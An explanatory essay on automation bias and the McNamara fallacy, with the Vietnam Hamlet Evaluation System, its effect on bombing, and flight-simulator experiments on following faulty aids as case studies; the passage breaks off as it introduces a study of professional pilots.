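# Overtrust in data-driven models: automation bias and the belief that complex systems can be fully quantified

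## Automation bias, over-reliance and the belief that everything can be measured

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a score, forecast, warning or recommendation but formally leaves the decision to that person. Examples include cockpit alarms, credit scores, programs that mark suspicious spots on X-rays, and chatbots that advise whether a rash needs a doctor. Many decision aids are more accurate than the people who use them, which is a good reason to have them. People and institutions still make two different kinds of mistakes with them.

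Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or lack of output, instead of checking other available evidence. It affects a person judging a particular case, with better evidence within reach. The McNamara fallacy, named after Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, is to base decisions on what can be measured and treat the rest as unimportant or unreal. It affects institutions, usually over years, and tends to begin with a sensible wish to count things. An agency that has stopped collecting whatever its model leaves out can no longer check the model against that evidence, as a pilot who doubts a warning light can by looking at another instrument.

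### Omission, commission, and two strengths of bias

The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, who studied pilots in the 1990s, sorted the mistakes into two types. An omission error is missing a problem because the decision aid did not flag it. For example, the aircraft drifts off its altitude, the autopilot gives no alert, and the pilot does not notice that the altimeter reading differs from the flight plan. A commission error is acting on a wrong output despite available evidence that contradicts it, as when pilots in a simulator followed an automated checklist and shut down a healthy engine.

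Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, treat reliance on a system as automation bias only when available evidence contradicts the system. A pilot who follows a bad navigation instruction shows automation bias if the instruments visibly disagree, but not if nothing contradicts the instruction. Evidence counts as available if someone with the right training could obtain it and recognise the contradiction with reasonable effort. On their view, an operator whose workload leaves no time to check anything does not show automation bias either, and the fault lies with whoever set the workload.

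Automation bias can be weak, when a person never consults the evidence that contradicts an automated aid, or strong, when the person knows of that evidence and follows the aid anyway. An experiment by Lyell and colleagues (2017), in which 120 final-year medical students wrote prescriptions in a simulated system, illustrates the weak form. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with working without an aid, partly because students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake.

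In a study of automation bias by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts showed a strong form of the bias, replacing their own figure with a contradictory one from the AI. Switching improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse, so on a simple count the experts would have done slightly better never to switch. Time pressure made the harmful switches more severe but not more common.

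In the weak form, people seem to use the output as a shortcut to avoid the effort of checking. Saving effort doesn't explain the strong form, which is usually attributed to too much trust in the machine. A trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) supports this explanation. Among players who had judged a partner very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated when they got no advice, and 44% cooperated when they got advice to do so that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

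A reviewer questioned whether such deference is always a bias, suggesting to Jovchevski and colleagues that it may be rational for someone unsure of their own judgment to defer to an aid with a good record. They reply with the example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy, but is not confident. The scoring system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain few gig workers, but defers anyway because the system has generally been right. This looks like misplaced trust, regardless of the officer's confidence.

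The reply is weaker for the pathologists. A bad result after a switch does not show that the switch was unreasonable. To judge whether it was, we need to know how often the aid is right and on which cases.

### What the reliance rates do and do not measure

Over-reliance is accepting a decision aid's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting its advice when it is right. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) gives the same plain definitions. As rates they are:

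over-reliance = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice

under-reliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

Suppose an aid is right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and a person working alone would be right in 800. If the person follows all the aid's advice without reading it, they accept all 100 wrong answers, so over-reliance is 100%, the worst possible score, and under-reliance is zero. They still make 900 correct decisions, 100 more than they would have made alone.

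Suppose a more conscientious person rejects 30 of the 100 wrong pieces of advice, but also 50 of the 900 right ones. Over-reliance falls to 70% and under-reliance is only 5.6%, but the person makes 880 correct decisions, 20 fewer than with blind acceptance. In a yes-or-no task, overriding the aid improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right, and here 30 out of 80 were. Because right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice, each percentage point of under-reliance causes as many errors as nine points of over-reliance.

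Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out the contradiction this produces in published experiments. Teams of a person and an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people should follow its advice more. Yet researchers find that most of the teams' errors come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people should follow it less. The conscientious person above makes 120 errors, 70 of them from accepting bad advice, but would still have done better by accepting all of the AI's advice.

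Their solution is to distinguish between how often the person sides with the AI when the two disagree and how well the person chooses when to do so. If the person and the aid in the example make their mistakes independently, they disagree in 260 cases. The aid is right in 180 of these and the person in 80. Someone who cannot tell these cases apart should always side with the aid, and gets 900 right. Someone who could always tell would get 980, because both are wrong in the other 20. So the person can contribute only by telling the cases apart. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prove that for a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong, expected accuracy rises steadily with the share of advice accepted. In the example, rejecting 100 of the 1,000 recommendations at random would leave about 820 correct decisions.

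Human oversight, in which a person is meant to check, correct or stop an automated system, does not automatically improve when that person is more sceptical. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate instead of recommending an answer reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how good the aid is and how serious each kind of error is. Counting correct decisions is not enough to judge this, because it gives a missed cancer the same weight as a needless second scan.

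Published over-reliance rates are not always comparable, because researchers use different denominators. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found no settled measure. The over-reliance formula it lists divides the number of correct first answers that people changed to wrong ones by the number of cases of initial disagreement. The formula leaves out initial agreements because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, when a person and an aid agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on it. But for the person who accepts everything, that formula gives 80 out of 260, or 31%, while the simpler rate gives 100% for the same behaviour.

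### Why an average is a poor guide to one case

So far, blind acceptance looks rather good in the example because the 1,000 cases are treated as interchangeable. Suppose instead 900 are of a common kind and 100 of a rare kind, with overall accuracy unchanged.

| | Common kind (900) | Rare kind (100) | All cases (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 870 (97%) | 30 (30%) | 900 (90%) |
| Person alone right | 720 (80%) | 80 (80%) | 800 (80%) |
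| Aid on common kind, person on rare kind | 870 | 80 | 950 |

The aid is still right in 90% of the 1,000 cases, but 70 of its 100 errors now fall on the rare kind of case, which makes up a tenth of the total. On those cases it does worse than a coin toss. This can happen when a pattern that holds for most people is reversed for a few. For example, irregular income may be a sign of trouble in a salaried employee but normal for a gig worker. A person who knows when to stop following the aid gets 950 of the 1,000 cases right.

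Calibrated trust matches how reliable the model is on the kind of case at hand. Here that means accepting the output nearly always for common cases and setting it aside for rare ones. The loan officer's mistake was to trust the model on an unusual applicant because it had been reliable on ordinary ones. This also answers the reviewer's doubt, at least partly. Deferring to a model with a good record is reasonable until one has a sign that the present case differs from those in the record.

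The figure of 950 assumes that the person can still do the task unaided. Losing that ability after relying on automation is called deskilling. If years of accepting the aid's answers lowered the person's accuracy on the rare kind from 80% to 30%, having a person there would no longer help, and the overall figure would fall back to 900. Measuring the aid's own accuracy would not reveal this loss.

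### The McNamara fallacy and the pull of numbers

Someone also has to know that the rare kind of case exists. If the records have no field for whatever makes those cases different, only the last column of the table above can be calculated, and the aid is described as "90% accurate".

In a 1971 speech to marketing executives, the pollster Daniel Yankelovich coined the term "McNamara fallacy" for the way institutions come to ignore what they can't measure. He described four steps. First, they measure whatever is easy to measure, which he thought fine as far as it goes. Second, they disregard what is hard to measure or give it an arbitrary number, which he called artificial and misleading. Third, they presume that what is hard to measure is not very important, which he called blindness. Fourth, they say that it does not exist, which he called suicide. He had in mind the Vietnam War, in which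 American officials tracked progress through body counts and, from 1967, computer scores for villages.

Yankelovich saw value in measurement and praised McNamara's methods in the same speech. The error begins at the second step, and often involves a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one wants to know. In cancer trials, for example, researchers often report how long patients live before their tumours grow, because that is quicker to establish than how long they live or how well. The oncologists Christopher Booth and Elizabeth Eisenhauer asked in 2012 whether the measure was meaningful or simply measurable. It may be useful as a stopgap, but using it becomes the fallacy when a drug that delays tumour growth counts as a success and nobody checks whether patients live longer or better.

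The McNamara fallacy also makes automation bias harder to see. By definition, automation bias requires contrary evidence that the person could have consulted. If an institution no longer gathers such evidence, its staff can repeatedly follow wrong outputs without making a commission error in the strict sense, and auditors reviewing their conduct would find nothing wrong.

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to numbers mostly because they are under pressure to defend their decisions, rather than because they admire science and imitate it. Unelected officials can be accused of being arbitrary or biased, and a decision made by calculation at least appears fair and impersonal, as if the official had not decided at all. In Florin and Porter's interview *the greatest number*, Porter says that quantitative methods emerged within a variety of institutions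 and "never simply by imitating science".

Porter's main American case is the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. According to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the Corps had little need for standard methods early in the twentieth century because people usually accepted its figures on its authority alone. Around 1940, utility companies and railroads began to attack its projects, and the resulting disputes over the economic figures led to strict rules of calculation. Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, adds that engineers practised cost-benefit analysis before economists took it up. On this account, agencies bind themselves to formulas when they are weak and distrusted, while a confident agency can use its judgment.

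Individuals act on the same motive. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools especially reliable at predicting behaviour. They preferred to use them anyway, because a score reduced their personal and professional risk in making the decision. This is not automation bias, since they did not overtrust the tools. Training them to be more sceptical would not address the problem, because they are sceptical already.

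However, distrust of officials is often deserved, and relying on their private discretion can also fail. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts American regulation, which is open, quantitative and adversarial, with a British style that was closed, informal and paternalistic. It attributes the British "mad cow" epidemic largely to government complacency, including the failure to set up a database of affected cattle and herds.

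### The case for following the formula

The strongest evidence for trusting models comes from a comparison that the psychologist Paul Meehl made in 1954. He collected about twenty studies in which clinicians and simple statistical rules predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a patient would respond to treatment or a parolee would reoffend. The rules matched or beat the clinicians in nearly all of them. In 1979, Robyn Dawes showed that even adding up a few relevant factors with equal weights often predicted better than an expert did. Meehl and William Grove reviewed 136 studies in 1996 and found that the statistical method did clearly better than the clinicians in 64, about as well in another 64, and worse in 8.

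Much of a rule's advantage over people comes from its consistency, since it always gives the same answer to the same facts. The findings also suggest that under-reliance is harmful rather than prudent. Experiments on algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment, also suggest this. So do more recent experiments that Guo and colleagues cite, in which people with an AI's advice did worse than the AI alone.

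Meehl also recognized that people should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should overrule the formula, which has no data on such a rare kind of case. But Dawes, David Faust and Meehl wrote in 1989 that experts left to themselves see too many such exceptions, and so override too often for reasons that turn out not to matter. The conscientious person with 30 good overrides out of 80 makes the same mistake.

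These studies cannot be used to defend a model against the McNamara fallacy, because each one scores the rule and the expert against a recorded outcome. They show that the rule predicts that outcome better than the expert does, but not whether it was the right outcome to record.

### One model, one error

Relying on models has a further drawback that cannot be seen by comparing one model with one expert. Suppose 1,000 people who all deserve a loan each apply to three lenders. If each lender has its own loan officer, and each officer wrongly refuses 20% of applicants independently of the others, there will be 600 wrong refusals. But the chance that all three officers refuse the same person is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so about eight people end up with no loan.

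If all three lenders instead use one model that wrongly refuses only 10%, the number of wrong refusals falls by half, to 300. But those refusals all fall on the same 100 people, who cannot borrow anywhere. Each lender makes better decisions than before, yet twelve times as many people are shut out. Who gets shut out is also not random. If the model fails mainly on a rare kind of applicant, that kind will make up most of the 100 every year until someone changes the model.

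Real loan officers are not independent. They share training, fashions and prejudices, and a prejudice common to a whole profession can shut people out as thoroughly as a shared model can. The more alike human judges already are, the less independence is lost by replacing them with a shared model. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared model can also harm the firms that use it. Employers who all adopt the same algorithm can end up with worse hires overall, even though the algorithm is more accurate than any one employer's own judgment.

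The same arithmetic applies to general-purpose chatbots, which give advice of every sort. At least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A shared error is easier to fix than a thousand separate ones, because a single correction fixes it for everybody. But someone has to notice the error first, usually by asking another judge, and that works only if the other judge isn't relying on the same model.

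## Scoring villages by computer in the Vietnam War

From 1967 to 1973, the United States graded nearly every hamlet in South Vietnam every month, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). This programme, the Hamlet Evaluation System, was meant to track "pacification", the effort to bring security, government services and economic development to the countryside and win people away from the communist insurgents, the Viet Cong.

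Robert McNamara asked for the system in October 1966. One of the army's favourite measures of progress at the time was the body count, the number of enemy dead that its units reported. Units exaggerated these counts and included dead civilians. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) cites an internal army report from 1970 that found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation that the body count encouraged troops to break the rules on when they could fire.

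According to Belcher's *Sensing, Territory, Population*, by 1966 officials had begun to doubt the body count and wanted a strategy aimed at the population's loyalty. So the hamlet ratings were partly an attempt to avoid the McNamara fallacy by recording schools, farm programmes and local government as well as fighting.

### What the advisers reported

American military advisers in about 250 districts filled in the forms. Districts averaged about 50 hamlets, and some had more than 100. *The American Experience with Pacification in Vietnam* (Cooper, Corson and colleagues, 1972) describes a first plan in which each adviser would have answered 191 yes-or-no questions about every hamlet. The American agencies in Saigon agreed that this was unmanageable, and the designers cut the form to 18 letter grades, nine on security and nine on development, plus a short list of questions about problems that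 month.

One of the 18 grades was for military incidents. An E meant that armed Viet Cong units were in the hamlet at night and sometimes by day. A C meant long-range fire at night and Viet Cong activity in neighbouring hamlets, and an A meant no incidents, even on nearby roads. Belcher points out that few advisers spoke good Vietnamese, so they depended on local officials and interpreters. A villager's account might pass through two other people before an adviser turned it into a grade.

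In the first version, a computer in Saigon turned the letter grades into numbers, from 1 for E to 5 for A, and took a plain average, which could hide danger. A hamlet with nine Ds for security and nine Bs for development averaged 3, a C, although a D for incidents meant frequent sniping on the roads and Viet Cong activity in the hamlet at night. Officials treated many C hamlets as relatively secure when they often were not.

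### From 169 answers to one letter

A revised version, which came into full use in 1970, was meant to depend less on each adviser's opinion. Advisers and their staff answered 169 questions, most of them quarterly, and the computer did all the grading. A 1971 glossary even defined "sporadically" as one to three times a month and "regularly" as more than half the time.

The program sorted most of the questions into 19 groups and calculated a score for each group. It began by giving the hamlet an equal chance, 20%, of belonging to each of the five classes from A to E. It then adjusted those chances after each answer by Bayes's rule:

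P(class | answer) = P(answer | class) × P(class) ÷ P(answer)

For example, suppose that advisers would report sniping in 5% of A hamlets, 10% of Bs, 20% of Cs, 30% of Ds and 35% of Es. (These figures are invented.) After a report of sniping, those are also the chances that the hamlet belongs to each class, because all five classes started out equally likely. The score is the average of the class values weighted by these chances:

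5 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.35 = 2.20

Suppose the adviser also reports that a friendly militia unit stayed in the hamlet, which happens in 90% of As, 80% of Bs, 60% of Cs, 40% of Ds and 20% of Es. By the same calculation, this one answer raises the score to 2.79, moving the hamlet from nearer a D to nearer a C.

The result depended on probabilities in the program that had a weak basis. Dell and Querubin found that, for one group of questions, the designers had sent officers a survey that began by telling them they had been selected to help design "a Bayesian processor". The officers' estimates varied widely. The designers threw out the most extreme ones and averaged the rest.

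Finally, the computer rounded each of the 19 scores to a whole number and combined them, two or three at a time, into one overall grade. When it combined two, it averaged the rounded scores and rounded down.

Rounding can give two almost identical hamlets different grades. In a simplified example with only two groups of questions, both hamlets score 3.20 on the first group, but one scores 2.49 on the second and the other 2.51. The first hamlet's scores round to 3 and 2, which average 2.5, and the computer rounds that down to 2, a D. The second hamlet's scores both round to 3, so it gets a C. The grades differ because of a 0.02 difference in one score, far smaller than the effect of the single answer about the militia. Yet a hamlet with 3.49 on both groups gets the same C as one with 2.51 on both.

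Planners could not see how close a hamlet was to the next grade because the computer never printed or saved the decimal scores, and the reports gave only each hamlet's overall grade. Decades later, Dell and Querubin had to reconstruct the scores from probability tables in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair and advisers' answers on old computer tapes, which had survived because of a lawsuit involving IBM.

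### Bombing on either side of a cut-off

More than half of American air attacks in South Vietnam were not responses to real-time intelligence. Commanders planned most of them in advance, to a quota, and considered the security of hamlets along with the goals for the region, the safety and position of friendly forces, and enemy movements.

Such a record makes it hard to tell what bombing did. If bombed hamlets later went over to the Viet Cong, planners may have picked hamlets that were already going that way. Dell and Querubin addressed this problem by comparing hamlets just below a rounding threshold with hamlets just above it. On average the two groups were alike before the computer graded them, so a sudden difference in bombing at the threshold should come from the grade. If the grade affected nothing except bombing, a sudden difference in later outcomes should come from the bombing.

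Hamlets just below a threshold had air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas in 5.4 percentage points more of the months in the next quarter, against an average of 28%. Ground operations, naval attacks and development teams showed no such jump. Nor did bombing after the 1969 trial, when the computer calculated the grades but nobody passed them on to planners. The jump was not the same at every threshold, as these approximate monthly chances of a strike show:

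| Threshold | Just above | Just below | Share of the sample near it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 5% | 10% | 35% |
| B to C | 25% | 30% | 46% |
| C to D | 50% | 50% | 16% |
| D to E | 55% | nearly 75% | 3% |

Two hamlets scored 2.49 and 2.51, one rated D and the other C, would on average have had the same chance of a strike, while two hamlets with scores just as close on either side of the line between A and B would have had different chances. The figures for the lower thresholds are rough because few hamlets had scores near them.

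The bombing backfired. The next table shows the estimated effect of going from no strikes to the average level of strikes over the rest of the American war.

| | Sample average | Effect of bombing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 |
| Viet Cong political branch active | 25% | +25 |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians in a given month | 16% | +9 |
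| Local government collects taxes systematically | 70% | −25 |
| All village committee posts filled | 84% | −21 |
| Access to primary school | 88% | −16 |
| Participation in non-communist civic organisations | 29% | −13 |

The guerrilla squads were made up of local people, so the first row suggests that villagers were joining the insurgency, not that insurgents were arriving from elsewhere. Dell and Querubin think grievance was probably a larger cause than lost livelihoods, because the economic effects were weaker and came later. Insurgents were hard to tell from civilians, and only half the bombs from a common type of bomber fell within 447 feet of the target.

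The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. For the guerrilla squads, the standard error implies a range of about 5 to 49 percentage points. Most of the outcomes come from the advisers' reports, and advisers might have described a hamlet differently after it was bombed. But military records and opinion surveys showed effects in the same direction.

Bombing also affected later ratings by making hamlets less secure. The next quarter's answers reflected this and lowered a hamlet's grade, which made more bombing likely. Later reports would then have confirmed the low grade, partly because the grade had helped cause the insecurity.

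The study shows that a rounded score changed where bombs fell, but not that the score alone decided any strike. Planners with detailed intelligence about an important target would have bombed it whatever its grade, and the estimates don't cover those places.

The study also does not show that planners believed the grades. A planner with a quota to fill might have used a grade simply because it was available. Until 1968 planners had to answer a detailed set of questions before allocating a flight, but the military shortened the procedure as the air war grew. Following the grade was also probably not automation bias in the strict sense, because the printout did not show when a hamlet graded B was almost an A. The report's designers, rather than the planners, could have prevented this by including decimals.

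### What went uncounted

Early in the war Edward Lansdale, an air force general and counterinsurgency specialist, reportedly told McNamara that his list of measures left out the feelings of ordinary rural people. McNamara is said to have added them in pencil and then erased them, reasoning that he could not measure them, so they could not be important. The anecdote fits Yankelovich's third step, presuming that what is hard to measure doesn't matter, so neatly that it deserves some caution.

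The Americans later tried to measure villagers' feelings. From March 1970, Vietnamese interviewers questioned 15 people in each of six randomly chosen hamlets per province every month. Dell and Querubin used these surveys to compare two neighbouring military regions, one where US marines had worked in small units alongside villagers and one where the army had relied on heavy firepower. People in the marines' region were 16 percentage points more likely to say that they liked Americans. This comparison is weaker than the one for bombing, and people may have told interviewers what they thought was safe, but the surveys showed that villagers could at least be asked about their feelings. Because the surveys covered only six hamlets per province each month, they could not provide a monthly figure for every hamlet.

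In 1995 *Newsweek* asked McNamara whether he had relied too heavily on the body count and other numbers. He said no, in an answer Watson quotes in *Looking Back on the Vietnam War*. He thought the mistake was the strategy, which used conventional military tactics instead of winning people's hearts and minds. But the numbers made it harder to see that the strategy was failing. The air force liked to count flights and tons of bombs, and those figures rise whether bombing weakens the enemy or helps it recruit.

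The revised hamlet ratings also relied less on the advisers' judgment. Advisers were not supposed to know which answers had lowered a hamlet's grade, which made it harder for them to manipulate the result. Cooper and colleagues considered this a drawback because an adviser who doesn't know why a hamlet scored badly doesn't know what to fix. They recommended combining the ratings with separate intelligence reports and written assessments by experienced observers.

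Independent checks had become weaker. A group in Saigon had been sending Vietnamese teams to repeat the questions in selected districts and to survey opinion there. Its work became more routine after 1968, when Robert Komer, the head of the pacification programme, left Vietnam. The embassy had also kept its own reporters in the provinces, but by 1971 only one junior officer still had that job.

### How far the ratings could be trusted

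In 1967 the army commissioned an outside review of the system's first version. Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968), in *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, visited 40 district teams and compared the advisers' ratings with those of analysts, hamlet chiefs and residents. They judged the system "reasonably reliable" for estimating trends in security. Agreement on development was less clear, and some individual grades looked questionable as a guide to a single hamlet. Advisers who knew Vietnamese tended to give more reliable ratings.

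Pool and colleagues said they had tested whether observers agreed, not whether they were right, because nobody had a true measure of pacification to compare the ratings with. A hamlet may be quiet because the government protects it, or because the Viet Cong control it and nobody resists, so several visitors could make the same mistake.

Dell and Querubin found no evidence that advisers were inflating their ratings. David Donovan, a former adviser, claimed in a 1985 memoir that advisers did inflate them over time, and that overworked officers collected the information hastily or left it to subordinates. Dell and Querubin doubt that his experience was typical, since scores tended to fall during the years they studied.

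Defenders of the system could also argue that earlier methods were flawed. Before 1967, advisers typed long narrative reports that few commanders read. In 1962, a Kennedy administration official complained that observers came back from the countryside with very different impressions, probably because they had seen different places. An earlier set of maps was also misleading. In one province, a South Vietnamese regiment moved from district to district, and attacks fell wherever it stayed. Officials marked the area as more secure, but attacks soared again once the regiment left.

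Asking the same questions everywhere was a real improvement. Belcher writes that it was also partly a guard against prejudice, at a time when many American advisers dismissed the Vietnamese as lazy or devious. South Vietnam had no reliable census, so the system became the only comprehensive record of where the hamlets were and how many people lived in them. Colonel Erwin Brigham, who helped to devise it, argued in 1970 that nobody could generalise about rural Vietnam without something like it. *The Haunting Rhymes of America's Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan* (Bithorn, 2014) urged commanders in Afghanistan to adopt a similar system because their own figures focused too much on the enemy.

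This is a good argument for using the ratings to follow the war across a country or a district, but a much weaker one for using a single hamlet's grade to help decide whether to bomb near it. Komer also thought critics objected less to the ratings than to the way officials used the totals to advertise progress, and he conceded that there was "much to this criticism".

The system produced about 90,000 pages of reports a month, according to History News Network. Cooper and colleagues found that managers made little use of such information to correct their programmes, and that much of it seemed to exist for its own sake. Yet the reports contained signs that the bombing was failing. Dell and Querubin got similar results without the thresholds, by comparing more heavily bombed hamlets with others. An analyst in 1971 could have made that comparison, but without the missing decimals would have struggled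 to rule out that planners had chosen to bomb hamlets that were already getting worse.

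## Flight-simulator experiments on following a faulty aid

In a NASA-funded experiment in the 1990s, most participants followed most of the aid's wrong instructions, even though the correct readings were on the same screen and the experimenters told everyone that those readings were always right. Planners in Vietnam, by contrast, could not see the score behind a hamlet's grade.

Earlier experiments had shown that people miss events when an automated aid fails to flag them. But people also miss events without an aid, so those misses might have been ordinary inattention. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people with and without an aid on the same events.

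### A hundred events and twelve failures

Eighty students each flew eight sessions of a little over eight minutes on a simplified flight simulator. Their main job was to continuously keep a moving circle lined up with the symbol for their own aircraft, using a joystick. They also had to press a red or blue button whenever the aircraft passed a triangle of that colour on a map, and other buttons when gauges moved into a red zone. If a student ignored a gauge, it went back to normal after ten seconds.

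Half of the students had a monitoring aid, a panel meant to announce each event and give instructions for responding to it. The other half had only the gauges and map. The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, gave no message for six and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. The experimenters warned the students with the aid that it could miss events or be wrong, but that the gauges and map were always correct.

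Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unflagged events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Any button press, even a wrong one, counted as noticing, so a miss means the student did not react at all. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nine of the 39 students in this part of the analysis followed all six, and one followed none.

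The published summary says that students without the aid "out-performed" those with it, which is true of the events on which the aid failed but not of the experiment as a whole. The scores in Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, break down as follows, with the third figure for unaided students calculated by subtraction.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
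| Aid correct (88) | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid gave no message (6) | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction (6) | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events (100) | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Compared with students who had no aid, those who had one responded correctly to about 11 more of the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer of the other 12, a net gain of about five. A student who followed every instruction perfectly and never looked at a gauge would have scored 88. The aided students scored almost the same, because they caught some of the aid's failures but got about five events wrong when its advice was right.

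### Doubting the aid and following it anyway

The aided students underestimated how reliable the aid was. When the experimenters asked them afterwards, they estimated on average that it had flagged 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions had been right. The true figure was 94% for both. This suggests that they did not simply trust the aid too much, because then they should have overestimated its reliability.

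These estimates make the students' behaviour look worse. Based on the scores in the table, students gained about 0.13 of a correct response on each event that the aid handled correctly and lost about 0.52 on each event where it failed. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, the gains and losses would have cancelled out when the aid was right on about 80% of events. But the students' own estimates imply that the aid both flagged the event and gave the right instruction only about two-thirds of the time (0.81 × 0.82). If the aid had been that unreliable, they would have done better without it.

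The students might have checked more if the aid had really failed that often. They also gave their estimates at the end, when the failures they had caught may have stood out in memory. Still, blind faith in the aid does not explain the result well. The students probably doubted the aid but still let it direct their attention, waiting for its messages before looking at the gauges because the joystick kept them busy.

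Students who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often tended to follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). Students who said the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map tended to follow more, and this link was stronger (0.66). These correlations come from 39 people who answered afterwards, and someone who had relied on the aid for an hour might well describe it as responsible.

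The aided students tracked no better with the joystick than the other group and found the experiment just as difficult. These results weaken the defence that they were saving their effort for the main task.

### Co-pilots, training and the word "Verify"

An obvious remedy is to add a second person. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tried this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other watched the same displays and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

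The pairs did no better than the students working alone. Across the whole study, people missed an average of 1.85 of the six unflagged events, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, so the second student added much less than an independent observer should. The multiplication problems may partly explain this, but two people relying on the same aid to alert them are not independent observers. People also tend to make less effort when they share a task. In a report on the research from 2000, Aviation Today describes Skitka and her colleagues extending this idea to the computer as a member of the team.

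The experimenters also varied what they told the students about checking:

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| You must check it | 3.31 |
| You must check it, and here are the two errors people tend to make | 2.59 |

Only the third kind of training made a statistically clear difference. Students who received it followed about a third fewer wrong instructions, but they did not miss fewer unflagged events. This may be because a wrong instruction can prompt trained students to remember the lesson, but nothing prompts them when the aid fails to flag an event.

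Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction, but it had no effect. It appeared whether the instruction was right or wrong, so it didn't show which ones needed checking. Researchers have since tested more elaborate changes to the display.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that standard remedies such as training, procedures and better design can add to the problem they are meant to solve. The crew study supports a milder conclusion, since telling people to check did no measurable harm and very little good.

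### Did they see the gauges?

A student who follows a wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauge (weak automation bias), or may have looked and believed the aid anyway (strong automation bias). A clearer display might help in the first case but would do little in the second, where the student has already seen the evidence and dismissed it.

Skitka tried to separate the two by removing the need to check the gauges. In one study, 70 students read about a pilot who hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer indicates a fire in engine 1, while the gauges indicate that engine 1 is fine and engine 2 is failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the reliability of the computer and of the gauges (90%, 80% or 50% each) and whether the nearest airport was close or far away.

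Skitka scored each choice to follow the computer as +1 and each choice to follow the gauges as −1, and the average was 0.01. Students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and showed no clear preference when the two were equally reliable. Similar stories about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. She concluded that people in the simulator had followed wrong instructions mainly because they had not looked at the gauges, rather than because they dismissed what the gauges showed.

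In the car and reactor stories, people also leaned towards whichever source recommended action. In the reactor story, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. In the simulator, the aid typically recommended an action when the gauges indicated none or a different one. Some of the errors that looked like deference to a computer may therefore have come from a preference for acting, though this cannot explain the events that students missed.

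The scenario studies are good evidence that students have no general preference for computers over gauges. They are weaker evidence about what happens in a cockpit, because students reading a scenario aren't also busy flying, and real instruments don't come with a stated reliability. The pathologists described earlier made their own estimates and then replaced them with the AI's, so at least some people do set aside evidence they have seen.

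Later experiments recorded what people looked at. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which readings stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them. In two earlier studies with a similar set-up, 21% of participants in one and 75% in the other accepted a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Most of them had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. People who had never seen the aid fail, for example during training, were especially likely to skip the checks.

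But skipped checks did not account for every error. Manzey and his colleagues found that some people discounted contradictory readings, and that others opened the right readings without taking them in. The second group had the evidence on screen and still didn't use it, which casts some doubt on Skitka's conclusion that people will use the evidence if designers make it easy to see.

### Pilots and a false fire warning

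In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a simulator with modern computerised displays. Professional pilots have more training and better habits than students flying for course credit, who might not care much about a gauge.

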